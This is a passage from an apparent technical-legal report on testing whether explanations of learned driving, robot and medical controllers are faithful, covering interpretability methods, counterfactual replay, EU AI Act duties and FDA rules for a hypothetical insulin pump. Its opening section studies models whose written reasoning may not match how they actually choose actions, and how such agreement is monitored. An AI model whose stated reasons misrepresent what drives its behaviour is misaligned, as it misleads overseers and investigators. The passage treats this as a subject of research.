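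| Model | Shift in path after a rewrite of the stated decision, as a share of the camera effect | Scenes where the path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's path depended least on the rewritten decision, but its words matched its path best. On a second data set, it went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes. Its text and path probably agree because both follow from the same view of the road, rather than because the text determines the path. For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the path about as well as a coin toss. The measure is crude, since a car that nudges slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. This may exaggerate the mismatch for models that mostly describe small nudges, but it seems unlikely to explain all of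 the gap.

A manufacturer could report 90% agreement between stated and actual manoeuvres without having shown that the stated reasons produced any of them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formalises this problem. It checks five links between a model's observations, its written reasoning and its actions, and counts the reasoning as consistent only if every link holds. The paper proves that a model that acts through its reasoning will always pass if each link is judged perfectly. But a model can also pass if it writes consistent reasons and computes its action by another route.

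An annotator compared the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples. Further training often improved the path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A model rewarded for consistent reasoning was 1.6 times as responsive to rare altered scenes as a leading model. This suggests that consistency is worth training for, though consistency does not prove faithfulness.

Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images. If a model had written that it was slowing for a parked lorry, they removed the lorry and ran the model again. The new reasoning never cited the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new reasoning. The tests looked at only one planned path at a time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* names closed-loop tests of this kind, in which the car drives on and meets the consequences, as the next step for the field. *Drive the Thoughts*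 (2026) explains that even monitoring whether the reasoning and the path agree on the road takes some work, because the text describes the scene while the path is a list of coordinates.

### Switching internal features on and off

Another approach ignores what the model writes and intervenes on its internal states. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, say a street with a pedestrian and the same street without. The researcher then repeats the empty-street run but copies in the internal state of one layer from the other run. If the network now brakes, that layer carries information about the pedestrian that the braking depends on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) writes the effect of patching layer $\ell$ as

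$$AcP(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output, "clean" is the run that supplies the state and "corrupt" is the run that receives it. Each layer and position needs a run of its own, which is expensive in a large model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch can carry several correlated variables at once or put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. A behaviour may also have more than one mechanism behind it, so that disabling one changes little.

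Patching a whole layer shows where information is but not what it means. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, did this with a driving model that scores possible paths and picks the best. They found one feature with a bad influence on several parts of the score, and two others closely correlated with it. With all three switched off, the car kept to the drivable area more often and the overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, but the score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

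Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the model's score from its original 0.524, so part of the gain only made up for that loss. The paper also describes the benchmark as open-loop. Still, the intervention shows that these features affected the model's choices. It does not show what they represent, so an engineer could use the result to repair the model but could not describe the cause to an investigator. Another feature has a readable meaning, a car close ahead, and it influenced the model's score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so the model had learned to treat a queue as a sign of a red light.

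In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features of robot-arm models by a fixed rule and kept only the names that held up on new runs. To test the features' effects, they held single features at a high value while a simulated robot worked. In the model OpenVLA, this made the arm move as named for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, and random features had little effect. In another model, a feature named for movement in one direction pushed the arm the opposite way along the same line, so an engineer who relied on the name would have predicted the wrong movement.

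Explaining failures was harder. A language model wrote short diagnoses from the record of active features and identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attributed this to the limited set of concepts they had named. Even a correctly named feature with a proven effect on the arm's movement may not explain why the robot dropped the bowl.

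### Counterfactual replay and a worked example

Counterfactual replay applies the same idea to a whole event. An investigator rebuilds the event in a simulator, changes one suspected factor and lets the controller act again from a point well before the failure. A sound test includes the following steps:

1. Replay the event unchanged, several times, to confirm that the failure recurs.
2. Write down what the explanation predicts before changing anything.
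3. Change the named factor and as little else as possible.
4. Make a dummy edit of similar size that should not matter, for comparison.
5. Make the same change in events that did not end in failure.

In a hypothetical example, a braking controller fails to stop for a pedestrian in 40 of 1,000 replayed approaches. An explanation tool ranks low contrast between the pedestrian's clothing and the background as the main reason. An engineer suspects glare from a low sun instead and tests both explanations.

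| Change | Original 40 that still fail | New failures among the other 960 | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Contrast corrected | 38 | 0 | 38 (3.8%) |
| Glare removed | 6 | 9 | 15 (1.5%) |

Correcting the contrast prevented 2 of the 40 failures, or 5%. If the 40 are a fair sample of this controller's failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If low contrast were the main cause, as the tool reported, correcting it should have prevented most of the 40. The engineer can therefore reject that explanation, though low contrast may have been decisive in two approaches. The tool may have identified contrast as the cause because low sun and poor contrast tend to occur together.

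Removing the glare prevented 34 of the 40 failures, or 85%, with an interval from 70% to 94%. It also caused 9 failures in 960 approaches that had gone well, or 0.9% (0.4% to 1.8%). The net effect is 25 fewer failures per 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. Each approach serves as its own comparison, so the uncertainty depends on the 34 + 9 = 43 approaches whose outcome changed. The standard error is

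$$\frac{\sqrt{43-25^2/1000}}{1000}\approx 0.0065$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.8 points.

Glare therefore passes the but-for test in 34 approaches, provided the edit changed nothing else that mattered. The edit probably also brightened the clothing's outline, but the contrast test shows that better contrast alone would have prevented few of these failures. Six failures still need another explanation. The engineer also hasn't found the defect yet, because glare is only a condition of the scene.

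An engineer should check each of the nine new failures individually. If an approach had no glare, the editing software must have changed something else. If it did have glare, the controller may have learned to slow down when the sun is low, and stopped doing so when the software removed the glare. In that case, a hood over the lens would prevent many failures but cause some new ones. An engineer who replayed only the 40 original failures would have missed the new ones and overstated the hood's benefit.

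Chance could produce a similar pattern, since the 40 approaches were selected only because they failed once. In the extreme case where every approach had the same 4% chance of failing on each run, repeating all 1,000 unchanged would turn about 38 of the 40 failures into successes and produce about 38 new failures among the rest. The contrast test rules this out here because it was also a repeat run, and 38 of the 40 failed again with no new failures elsewhere. The engineer should still repeat the unchanged approaches, because in most investigations no other test will happen to rule out chance.

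### Where a replay can mislead

Edited images are the most obvious weakness of these tests. Atrey and colleagues distinguish edits that change pixels without changing anything in the game from "fat-hand" edits, which change more than the researcher intended. Manalu and colleagues guarded against both kinds. Five people rated three object-removal programs on realism and on how well they preserved the rest of the scene, and the best averaged 4.61 out of 5. The team then discarded scenes by hand, including any in which a car had been removed but the red glow of its tail lights remained. Changing the simulated world before the simulator draws the image avoids many of these flaws, but the quality of the result is limited by the quality of the simulator.

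Causes can also act together. In the example, the six remaining failures might disappear if the engineer removed the glare and corrected the contrast as well. Contrast would then matter after all, but only once the glare was gone. Similarly, in the earlier case of the simulated car, an investigator had to remove two obstacles together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten suspected factors give 1,024 versions of each event. De Haan and colleagues avoided testing every combination by assuming that the effects of separate inputs add up, but that assumption fails when causes interact.

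When the controller brakes earlier in a closed-loop replay than it did in the real event, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would see, so the simulator has to generate new ones. It also has to model how other road users respond. A simulated pedestrian who keeps to the recorded path may walk into a car that has already stopped, where a real one would have paused. The investigator must also choose when to start the replay. If it starts too late, the car may be past the point where braking could help, and a true cause will appear to have no effect. If it starts too early, small differences can grow until the car arrives a second later and misses the pedestrian for reasons unrelated to the edit.

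Many driving and robot models choose actions partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. Manalu and colleagues compared runs that shared a random seed, the number that fixes those choices, and used three seeds. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) likewise uses the same random noise for the original and altered runs. Where this is impossible, the investigator has to replay the event several times and count the failures. If the unchanged event ends in failure in seven replays out of ten, one success after an edit doesn't show that the edit prevented the failure, because a replay would succeed 30% of the time anyway. Three successes in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. To repeat a run exactly, the investigator needs the original weights, software version, sensor data and random seed, which are available only if the manufacturer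 kept them.

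## Meeting the EU AI Act's documentation, logging and instruction duties

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its manufacturer) to write and record a great deal, most of it before anything goes wrong. An insulin pump with a learned dosing controller is a good test of how much this material can reveal about a failure, because the duties will apply to it directly from August 2028 unless the law changes first.

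Suppose a network sets an insulin pump's dose every five minutes from recent glucose readings, the insulin already delivered and the time of day. In training, it has learned to treat a fast rise around dinner time as the start of a meal. One evening a faulty sensor reports such a rise, although the wearer has eaten nothing. The pump doses for a meal, and the wearer's glucose falls dangerously low. The manufacturer believes that the network was responding to a high glucose level. This explanation is plausible, since pumps are meant to do that, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the time of day. If an engineer replayed the same readings with the clock set to ten in the morning, the dose would be much smaller.

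### The technical file

Article 11 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text with the Omnibus changes, requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must "demonstrate" that the system meets the Act's requirements. A device manufacturer prepares a single file for both the Act and the device regulation. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

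Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. The items closest to an explanation are "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices with their rationale, the goal of the optimisation, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The pump's manufacturer would describe the network's inputs and structure, the hard limits on any dose, and a training score that rewards time in the healthy range and penalises lows. It would also explain why its engineers chose five-minute steps. These descriptions cover what the engineers decided but not what the network learned, so they could all be true even if no one at the company knew about the dinner-time rule.

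"Parameters" can't sensibly mean each of a network's weights here, so a manufacturer will probably take it to mean the inputs and may provide a SHAP ranking of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that such a ranking fails the Act's transparency requirement when inputs are correlated, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the top-ranked input. A pump's inputs are correlated, since each glucose reading is close to the one before. But the legal conclusion goes too far, because patients wear a pump that runs one trained network, and a ranking that changes after retraining may have described each version correctly. A ranking made for one version is still no evidence about the next, so the manufacturer has to redo it with every update.

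A statement that the dose depends mainly on the current glucose level would probably pass. An assessor could compare it with the dated and signed test reports that Annex IV requires, but those would normally record how long patients stayed in range rather than which input drove the dose. The manufacturer could easily find the error by feeding the network the same readings at different hours. Annex IV would then require it to list dinner-time dosing among the "foreseeable unintended outcomes". If the manufacturer never runs the test, it won't know to list this outcome, and its file will look just as complete.

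### Logs

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale and supervise its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. The institute suggests recording the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and giving every data set and training run its own identifier so that engineers can trace a model back to the data it was trained on.

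A provider therefore has a wide choice of what to log. Both logs in this table arguably satisfy Article 12, but only the fuller one would let an investigator check the manufacturer's account of the overdose.

| Item | Bare log | Log that allows a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | Time and amount delivered | The dose the network requested as well as the one the pump delivered |
| Glucose | Readings that set off an alarm | Every reading the network received, before and after filtering |
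| Wearer's actions | None | Meals announced, settings changed, doses cancelled |
| Software | Version number | Version number, with an archived copy of the weights |
| Chance | None | The random seed, if the controller uses one |

Storage limits do not justify keeping only the bare log in a pump. At one decision every five minutes, the network makes 288 a day. Recording 100 four-byte numbers for each decision would take about 115 kilobytes a day, or 21 megabytes in six months. A car with several cameras produces far more data, so choosing what to discard is a real engineering problem there.

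A harmonised standard may eventually settle how much logging is enough, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging (prEN 18229-1), went out for comment in May 2026. It covers AI systems in every sector and groups the events to log by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, identifying a possible substantial modification, or monitoring after sale. The draft sets requirements for deciding which events to log, so providers will probably still have to choose the events for each product and defend the choice. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft but that neither text was finished.

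### Instructions and the output a deployer must interpret

Article 13 requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement suits an advisory system better than a controller. A doctor can interpret a suggested diagnosis and decide whether to use it, whereas a pump acts on its own output before anyone has seen it. With a controller, it is more useful to interpret its behaviour over time, so that someone knows when to step in.

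The article may also not cover the person who most needs the information. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national representatives, warns in MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025) that "deployer" does not mean the same as "user", a term that includes lay people in device law. Someone who wears a pump at home is therefore a user but not a deployer. The clinic that supervises the treatment may be a deployer, and the device regulation separately requires instructions that the wearer can follow.

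The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. For the pump, a good entry would warn that a fast rise in the readings in the early evening can trigger a meal dose even if the wearer has not eaten, and explain how to check the sensor. An entry that attributed large doses to high glucose alone would be easier to read but misleading.

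Article 13 is stricter than the rules on the technical file in one respect, because it requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A false explanation in them therefore breaches the Act, even if it is convincing. But the article does not require anyone to test the explanation, and a notified body that reads a sensible sentence about high glucose has no particular reason to doubt it.

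### Does Article 13 require explanation methods?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a provider has to supply an explanation method, such as SHAP or a saliency map. MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, gives the broadest reading. MDCG describes transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" for high-risk devices and expects manufacturers to provide "interpretation tools" so that deployers can understand an AI component's logic, limitations and behaviour. The guidance is not binding, as its opening states, and only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

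Several papers link the Act's requirements to explanation methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats the articles on documentation, transparency and oversight as explainability requirements and assesses LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods against them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 13 into a checklist for auditors, which includes whether the system explains individual outputs through techniques such as feature attribution. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which uses a method that produces heatmaps, describes a suitable explanation method as crucial for human oversight. It also warns providers against "XAI-wash", the use of explanations to make an unsuitable system look acceptable.

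Their case has some support in the text. The duty in Article 13(1) to make output interpretable has no exception, and a recital says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Annex IV also requires an assessment of the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation" of outputs, which suggests that at least some providers will need such measures.

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, several of them at the European Commission, concluded in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023) that the draft Act did not require explanation methods or ban opaque models, and instead pursued its aims through documentation and human oversight. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) objects that the Act sets no thresholds for explainability and does not refer to it. The adopted Act still sets no thresholds, but the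 second objection no longer holds because Article 13 mentions information "relevant to explain its output".

The phrase "where applicable" is the best evidence against a general duty to explain outputs. It qualifies both the requirement that the instructions describe a system's capabilities for explaining its output and the requirement that they include information for interpreting that output. A provider whose system has no such capability seems to have nothing to describe. Article 13(1) also ties the degree of transparency to what providers and deployers need to meet their own obligations. A deployer's main obligations are to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs, and none of these obviously requires a reason for each dose.

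The narrower reading is better because Article 13 requires that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly, but leaves the means to the provider. For some systems, an explanation method may be the only practical way to achieve this. For a pump, a tested description of when it gives large doses would probably help a clinic more than a bar chart of SHAP values. A drawback of the narrower reading is that a provider that supplies explanations takes on a legal risk that a competitor that supplies none avoids, since anything in the instructions must be correct.

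Even a duty to supply explanations might not help much. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that the people who give and receive an explanation often have opposing interests, and that many different post-hoc explanations can fit the same output. After an overdose, the pump's manufacturer could choose the explanation method and settings that gave the result it preferred, without writing anything it knew to be false. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* identifies two further legal problems in the draft Act. An explanation tool can itself meet the definition of an AI system, so the law may treat it separately from the system it explains. And without guidance on how to certify transparency, providers might in effect regulate themselves.

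Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose explanation cards that state how far an explanation can be trusted, based on mathematical guarantees derived from the model itself. In their main example, a lender uses a model to refuse a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank, and the explanation suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold after two years of saving, but with a complicated model either assumption can be wrong.

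One of those guarantees is stability. If $f(x)\geq t$ means that the model approves input $x$, a suggested change leading to $x_C$ is stable when there are limits $l$ and $u$ around it such that

$$f(x)\geq t \quad\text{for all } l<x<u$$

In other words, every applicant inside the box gets the loan. A similar card for a pump might state that the controller would have given no meal dose if the readings had risen by less than a certain amount per minute, at any hour from five to nine and from any starting level between two given values. Writing such a card would expose the false claim about high glucose, because someone would have to work out where it held. Günther and colleagues think the cards might help providers to meet some of the Act's requirements. They designed them for tables of data, which is close to what a pump receives, but a card listing ranges for a million pixels in an image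 would mean little to anyone. A card also describes a single decision, so it would miss a mistake that built up over an hour of dosing.

A draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, may narrow the disagreement. It is meant to provide terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Until one of these texts settles the matter, a device manufacturer should ask its notified body early how much weight it gives to MDCG 2025-6.

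### Human oversight

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist trusting it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article refers to the interpretation tools "available", but again creates no duty to supply one.

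In a closed loop nobody approves individual actions, so oversight depends mostly on limits and alarms. A pump might have a maximum dose per hour that the network can't exceed, an alarm for falling glucose and a button that suspends delivery. MDCG treats such measures as part of ordinary risk control, which puts safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and then information. It also warns that a person's power to intervene can be dangerous. For example, software for a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let someone interrupt a critical step if that would put the patient at risk.

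None of these measures requires knowing why the network chose a dose, so a provider could satisfy much of Article 14 without any explanation. A false explanation could make oversight worse. If the pump's screen showed "correcting high glucose" during the dinner-time overdose, the wearer might leave it running, whereas "dosing for a meal" would have revealed the mistake. Usability tests might not catch this, because people can understand a message that is untrue. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft oversight standard prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

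### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that it can check whether they still comply and whether they need corrective or preventive action. The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical file. The Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for this plan with guidance that will include a template and is due by 2 September 2027.

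For the pump, the plan might track severe lows per thousand days of use, broken down by hour, sensor model and software version. Article 72 does not require the manufacturer to explain a pattern in those figures. But if the pattern shows that the pump presents a risk to health or safety, Article 20 requires the manufacturer to "immediately investigate the causes", even if nobody has been hurt. Monitoring is more likely than any other routine duty to expose the false explanation. If high glucose alone caused the large doses, overdoses after sensor faults should not cluster around dinner time. A manufacturer that reports only a yearly total would miss this cluster, so the choice of breakdown matters more than the amount of data.

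### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, between its system and the incident. The provider must normally report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it follows up with a complete one.

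The causal link here runs from the AI system to the harm. If a learned lift controller moves a lift with the doors open and injures someone, a log of the command to move is enough to trigger the report, even if the provider doesn't know why the controller gave it. After reporting, the provider must "without delay, perform the necessary investigations", including a risk assessment and corrective action. That wording is less explicit than Article 20, which requires the provider to investigate the causes.

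Article 73 also protects the evidence. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect "any subsequent evaluation of the causes of the incident". For a learned controller, retraining would be an obvious breach, and so would a diagnostic session that overwrote the weights or cleared the memory. Replaying the event on an exact copy should be safe because it leaves the original unchanged. The provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission.

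Two situations fit the wording badly. A provider may want to send a repaired network to every lift at once. This is corrective action, not an investigation, but it could still destroy the version that failed. The other is a controller that keeps learning in use, which alters itself without any investigation. In both cases, the sensible course is to freeze the system and archive the weights, software and logs before doing anything else.

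A false explanation can go undetected in this process if the corrective action happens to work, or if the failure is too rare to recur soon. Suppose the lift's provider blames a door sensor and replaces it, when the controller had learned to ignore that sensor at busy times. The report would look complete until the next accident. Article 73 sets no standard of proof for the investigation's findings and does not require a replay.

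Article 73 also applies to fewer controllers than its wording suggests. It doesn't cover cars and factory robots because their sector laws are in Section B. For medical devices, it requires providers to report only incidents that involve a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists that category separately from physical injury and from serious harm to property or the environment. The overdose would therefore be reported under the device regulation, which has its own duty to investigate and an almost identical limit on altering the device. Article 73 applies more fully to lifts and other remaining Section A products, and to critical infrastructure unless equivalent reporting rules already cover it.

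Articles 72 and 73 probably do not bind providers of Section A products until August 2028, when the Chapter III rule that makes those products high-risk starts to apply to them. The grace period for models already on sale by then supports this reading. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the date as 2 August 2026, which has some basis because the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III and both articles are in Chapter IX. A provider that sells lifts could still reasonably set up its reporting procedure now.

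### Why the right to an explanation seldom reaches a controller

The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not apply to most physical controllers, for three reasons. First, it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a pump or lift is outside it. Second, it excludes critical infrastructure, the Annex III category most likely to contain learned controllers, such as those that manage traffic or water. Third, it applies only to a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, and in a closed loop the deployer takes no such decision.

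Data protection law goes further for the people it covers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

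This right comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, since it concerns what the system did and can be met with a testable counterfactual. But it covers only people subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A driverless car that fails to brake has not assessed the pedestrian as an individual in the way a credit check assesses a customer, even if its cameras recorded the pedestrian's face. The wearer of the pump has a better argument, because the pump processes that person's health data and the dose can affect them significantly. The wearer would still have to persuade a court that a dose every five minutes is a "decision" under a law written with credit and recruitment in mind.

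### The four questions

The routine file does not have to name a cause. But once a provider knows that its system presents a risk, Article 20 requires it to investigate the causes, even if no incident has happened. After a serious incident involving a controller it covers, Article 73 also requires an investigation, and its ban on spoiling the evidence implies that someone will evaluate the causes. Neither article specifies how deep the investigation must go, so "the controller misjudged the situation" might be accepted as a finding.

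No one has to check the explanation against the controller, but a notified body can. The amended Article 43 preserves its powers to demand further tests, to run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, when other means have failed, to obtain the trained model. An assessor who doubted the statement about high glucose could ask for the ten-o'clock test. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office power to order companies to explain their systems, but that power does not cover AI in Annex I products or critical infrastructure.

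The Act only partly requires anyone to keep the data for the check. Providers must keep the technical file for ten years, but they must keep logs under their control for at least six months, and the Act does not guarantee that those logs contain the data needed for a replay. A patient who first complains a year after an overdose may find that the pump's readings are gone, even though the technical file describing the pump still exists.

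A wrong explanation can lead to a fine. Incorrect instructions breach Article 13, and the maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving a notified body or authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure is the limit in each case. To impose either fine for a false explanation, an authority would first have to show that it was false, which is difficult if the provider kept only the bare log.

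## Preparing an FDA submission for a learned medical controller

US device law imposes a clearer duty than the AI Act does to find the cause of a failure. That duty comes from quality and injury-reporting rules that cover all devices, not from the guidance on AI. A manufacturer that prepares only what the AI guidance recommends will thoroughly document its model and tests, but may still be unable to explain why a dose was wrong. The insulin pump that learned to treat a fast rise in glucose around dinner time as a meal shows how this can happen.

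### The route to market

The pump's controller would probably fall under 21 CFR 862.1356, which covers "interoperable automated glycemic controllers". These devices calculate doses from glucose readings and other inputs, and command a connected pump to deliver them. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) traces the category to one product, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ software. In December 2019 the agency put this type of device in class II, the middle of the three US risk classes, whereas the EU puts closed-loop dosing in its highest risk class.

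Later manufacturers can therefore use premarket notification, or 510(k), which requires them to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Insulet took this route with its Omnipod 5 algorithm, which FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, six months after receiving the submission.

The regulation applies equally to learned and hand-written controllers. Under the draft AI guidance, FDA can find a device with AI equivalent to one without it if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The pump's manufacturer would argue that a network and a formula raise the same questions: how long the controller keeps glucose in range and how often it causes severe lows. A reviewer might answer that a network, unlike a formula, can learn an unintended dependence on the time of day. If that view prevailed, the manufacturer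 would need a slower route to market.

It makes sense to discuss this early with FDA through the Q-Submission programme, which gives manufacturers feedback before they apply. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends such a discussion for any controller that uses machine learning, because the document offers no specific advice on the learned part.

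### Model, data and validation

The draft AI guidance recommends a model description detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". For the pump, that covers the network's inputs, outputs and architecture, the loss function (the score that training is designed to minimise), the training settings and any pre-trained model used as a starting point. Such a description covers how to build the network but doesn't explain how it makes decisions. Another engineer who followed it with the same data could easily produce a second network with the same dinner-time rule, and might not notice the rule either.

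FDA treats the model as part of the device's mechanism of action, so it also wants to know where the data came from, how the manufacturer cleaned them and how it kept the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. In the draft, FDA warns about confounders, such as a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas, which a model can learn to recognise instead of the disease. If the test data contain the same confounder, the model can score well despite this mistake. Testing at separate sites would not expose the pump's rule, because people in every city eat in the evening.

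The manufacturer should fix its endpoints, success criteria and statistical analysis before it runs the validation study. FDA also recommends analysing subgroups, because an acceptable overall result can hide a poor one. Suppose the manufacturer simulates 240 sensor faults spread evenly over the day, and sets a limit of 10% on the share that cause a severe low. If ten of them do, the overall rate is about 4%, which meets the limit, but the rate at some times of day could still exceed 10%.

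| Simulated sensor faults | Severe lows | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 10 | 4.2% (2.0% to 7.5%) |
| The 20 in the two hours around dinner | 10 | 50% (27% to 73%) |
| The other 220 | 0 | 0% (0% to 1.7%) |

The controller passes, although half of the faults around dinner lead to a severe low. FDA generally recommends subgroups that include sex, age, race, clinical site and equipment, plus conditions of use where they apply. It does not name the hour of the day, so the company would have to think of that subgroup itself.

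The labelling should state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs, its degree of automation, the data behind it, its performance and all its known limitations. Material for patients should be at a suitable reading level. The manufacturer can put much of this in a model card, an optional summary whose suggested contents include "known biases or failure modes". If the manufacturer has found the dinner-time rule, the model card should include it.

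### What the AI guidance says about explainability

In the draft, FDA does not generally recommend explaining individual outputs. It says explainability tools may help with transparency and users' confidence, but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" unless the manufacturer designs them well and validates them for the people who will use them. FDA also accepts that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network well enough for a user to completely understand the basis of its recommendations.

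The draft recommends "appropriate testing" as the remedy, but whether this would catch a false message depends on what is tested. The draft's usability advice concerns whether people can find, understand and apply information, and a false message such as "correcting high glucose" could pass that kind of test. The wording would also allow testing the message against the controller, but the draft does not specifically recommend it. The draft also cites research in which model cards increased users' trust, which is a benefit only if the card is accurate.

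FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency took a similar position in June 2024, in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The agencies define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the relevant audiences clearly. That information includes the intended use, development, performance and, "when available", the logic, meaning how the device reached a result. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person understands. Much like "where applicable" in Article 13 of the AI Act, "when available" makes the disclosure conditional, so a manufacturer whose network has no readable logic can still follow the principles by communicating everything else well.

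### What closed-loop rules add

The rules for closed-loop devices are older and more practical. The special controls in 862.1356 bind the manufacturer, because a controller must meet them to stay in class II. The 2023 guidance on closed-loop control is broader but is only a recommendation.

The special controls require clinical data from the intended population, a study showing that users can operate the device safely, and evidence that therapy stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump. FDA's closed-loop guidance also recommends testing foreseeable worst cases, including differences between patients, changes within one patient, meals, sensor noise and sensor dropout. The manufacturer can run many of these tests on simulated patients, or connect the real hardware to a simulated patient. It should then compare the simulation's predictions with independent data to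 show that the simulation is credible.

A manufacturer that has built a credible simulated patient for its submission has most of what it needs for a counterfactual replay. After an overdose, it can rerun the simulation with a different hour and the same readings. The guidance presents simulation mainly as a way to design and evaluate the device, so few readers would take it as advice on investigations.

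The display should show the user the current mode, how much insulin the device is delivering and has delivered, and whether it is approaching its limits. If a fault makes the device switch to a fallback mode, the display should clearly explain why. This is the closest the closed-loop guidance comes to recommending an explanation of a particular action, and it does not recommend giving a reason for each dose. The switch is easy to explain because programmers normally write the rule for it by hand, so the software can report the condition that triggered it, such as a disconnected sensor.

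A closed-loop device can also mask a patient's deterioration. As the controller keeps adjusting the therapy, the measured variable may stay normal and no alarm sounds. FDA therefore recommends showing the history of therapy delivery as well as the patient's current state.

**Recording.** FDA lists "failure to correctly determine the root cause of device malfunctions" among the health risks of glycemic controllers, and answers it with tests of the device's logging. Few official texts treat a wrong explanation as a danger to patients. The binding minimum record is narrow, however. The controller must store:

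- the commands it issues and the confirmations it receives
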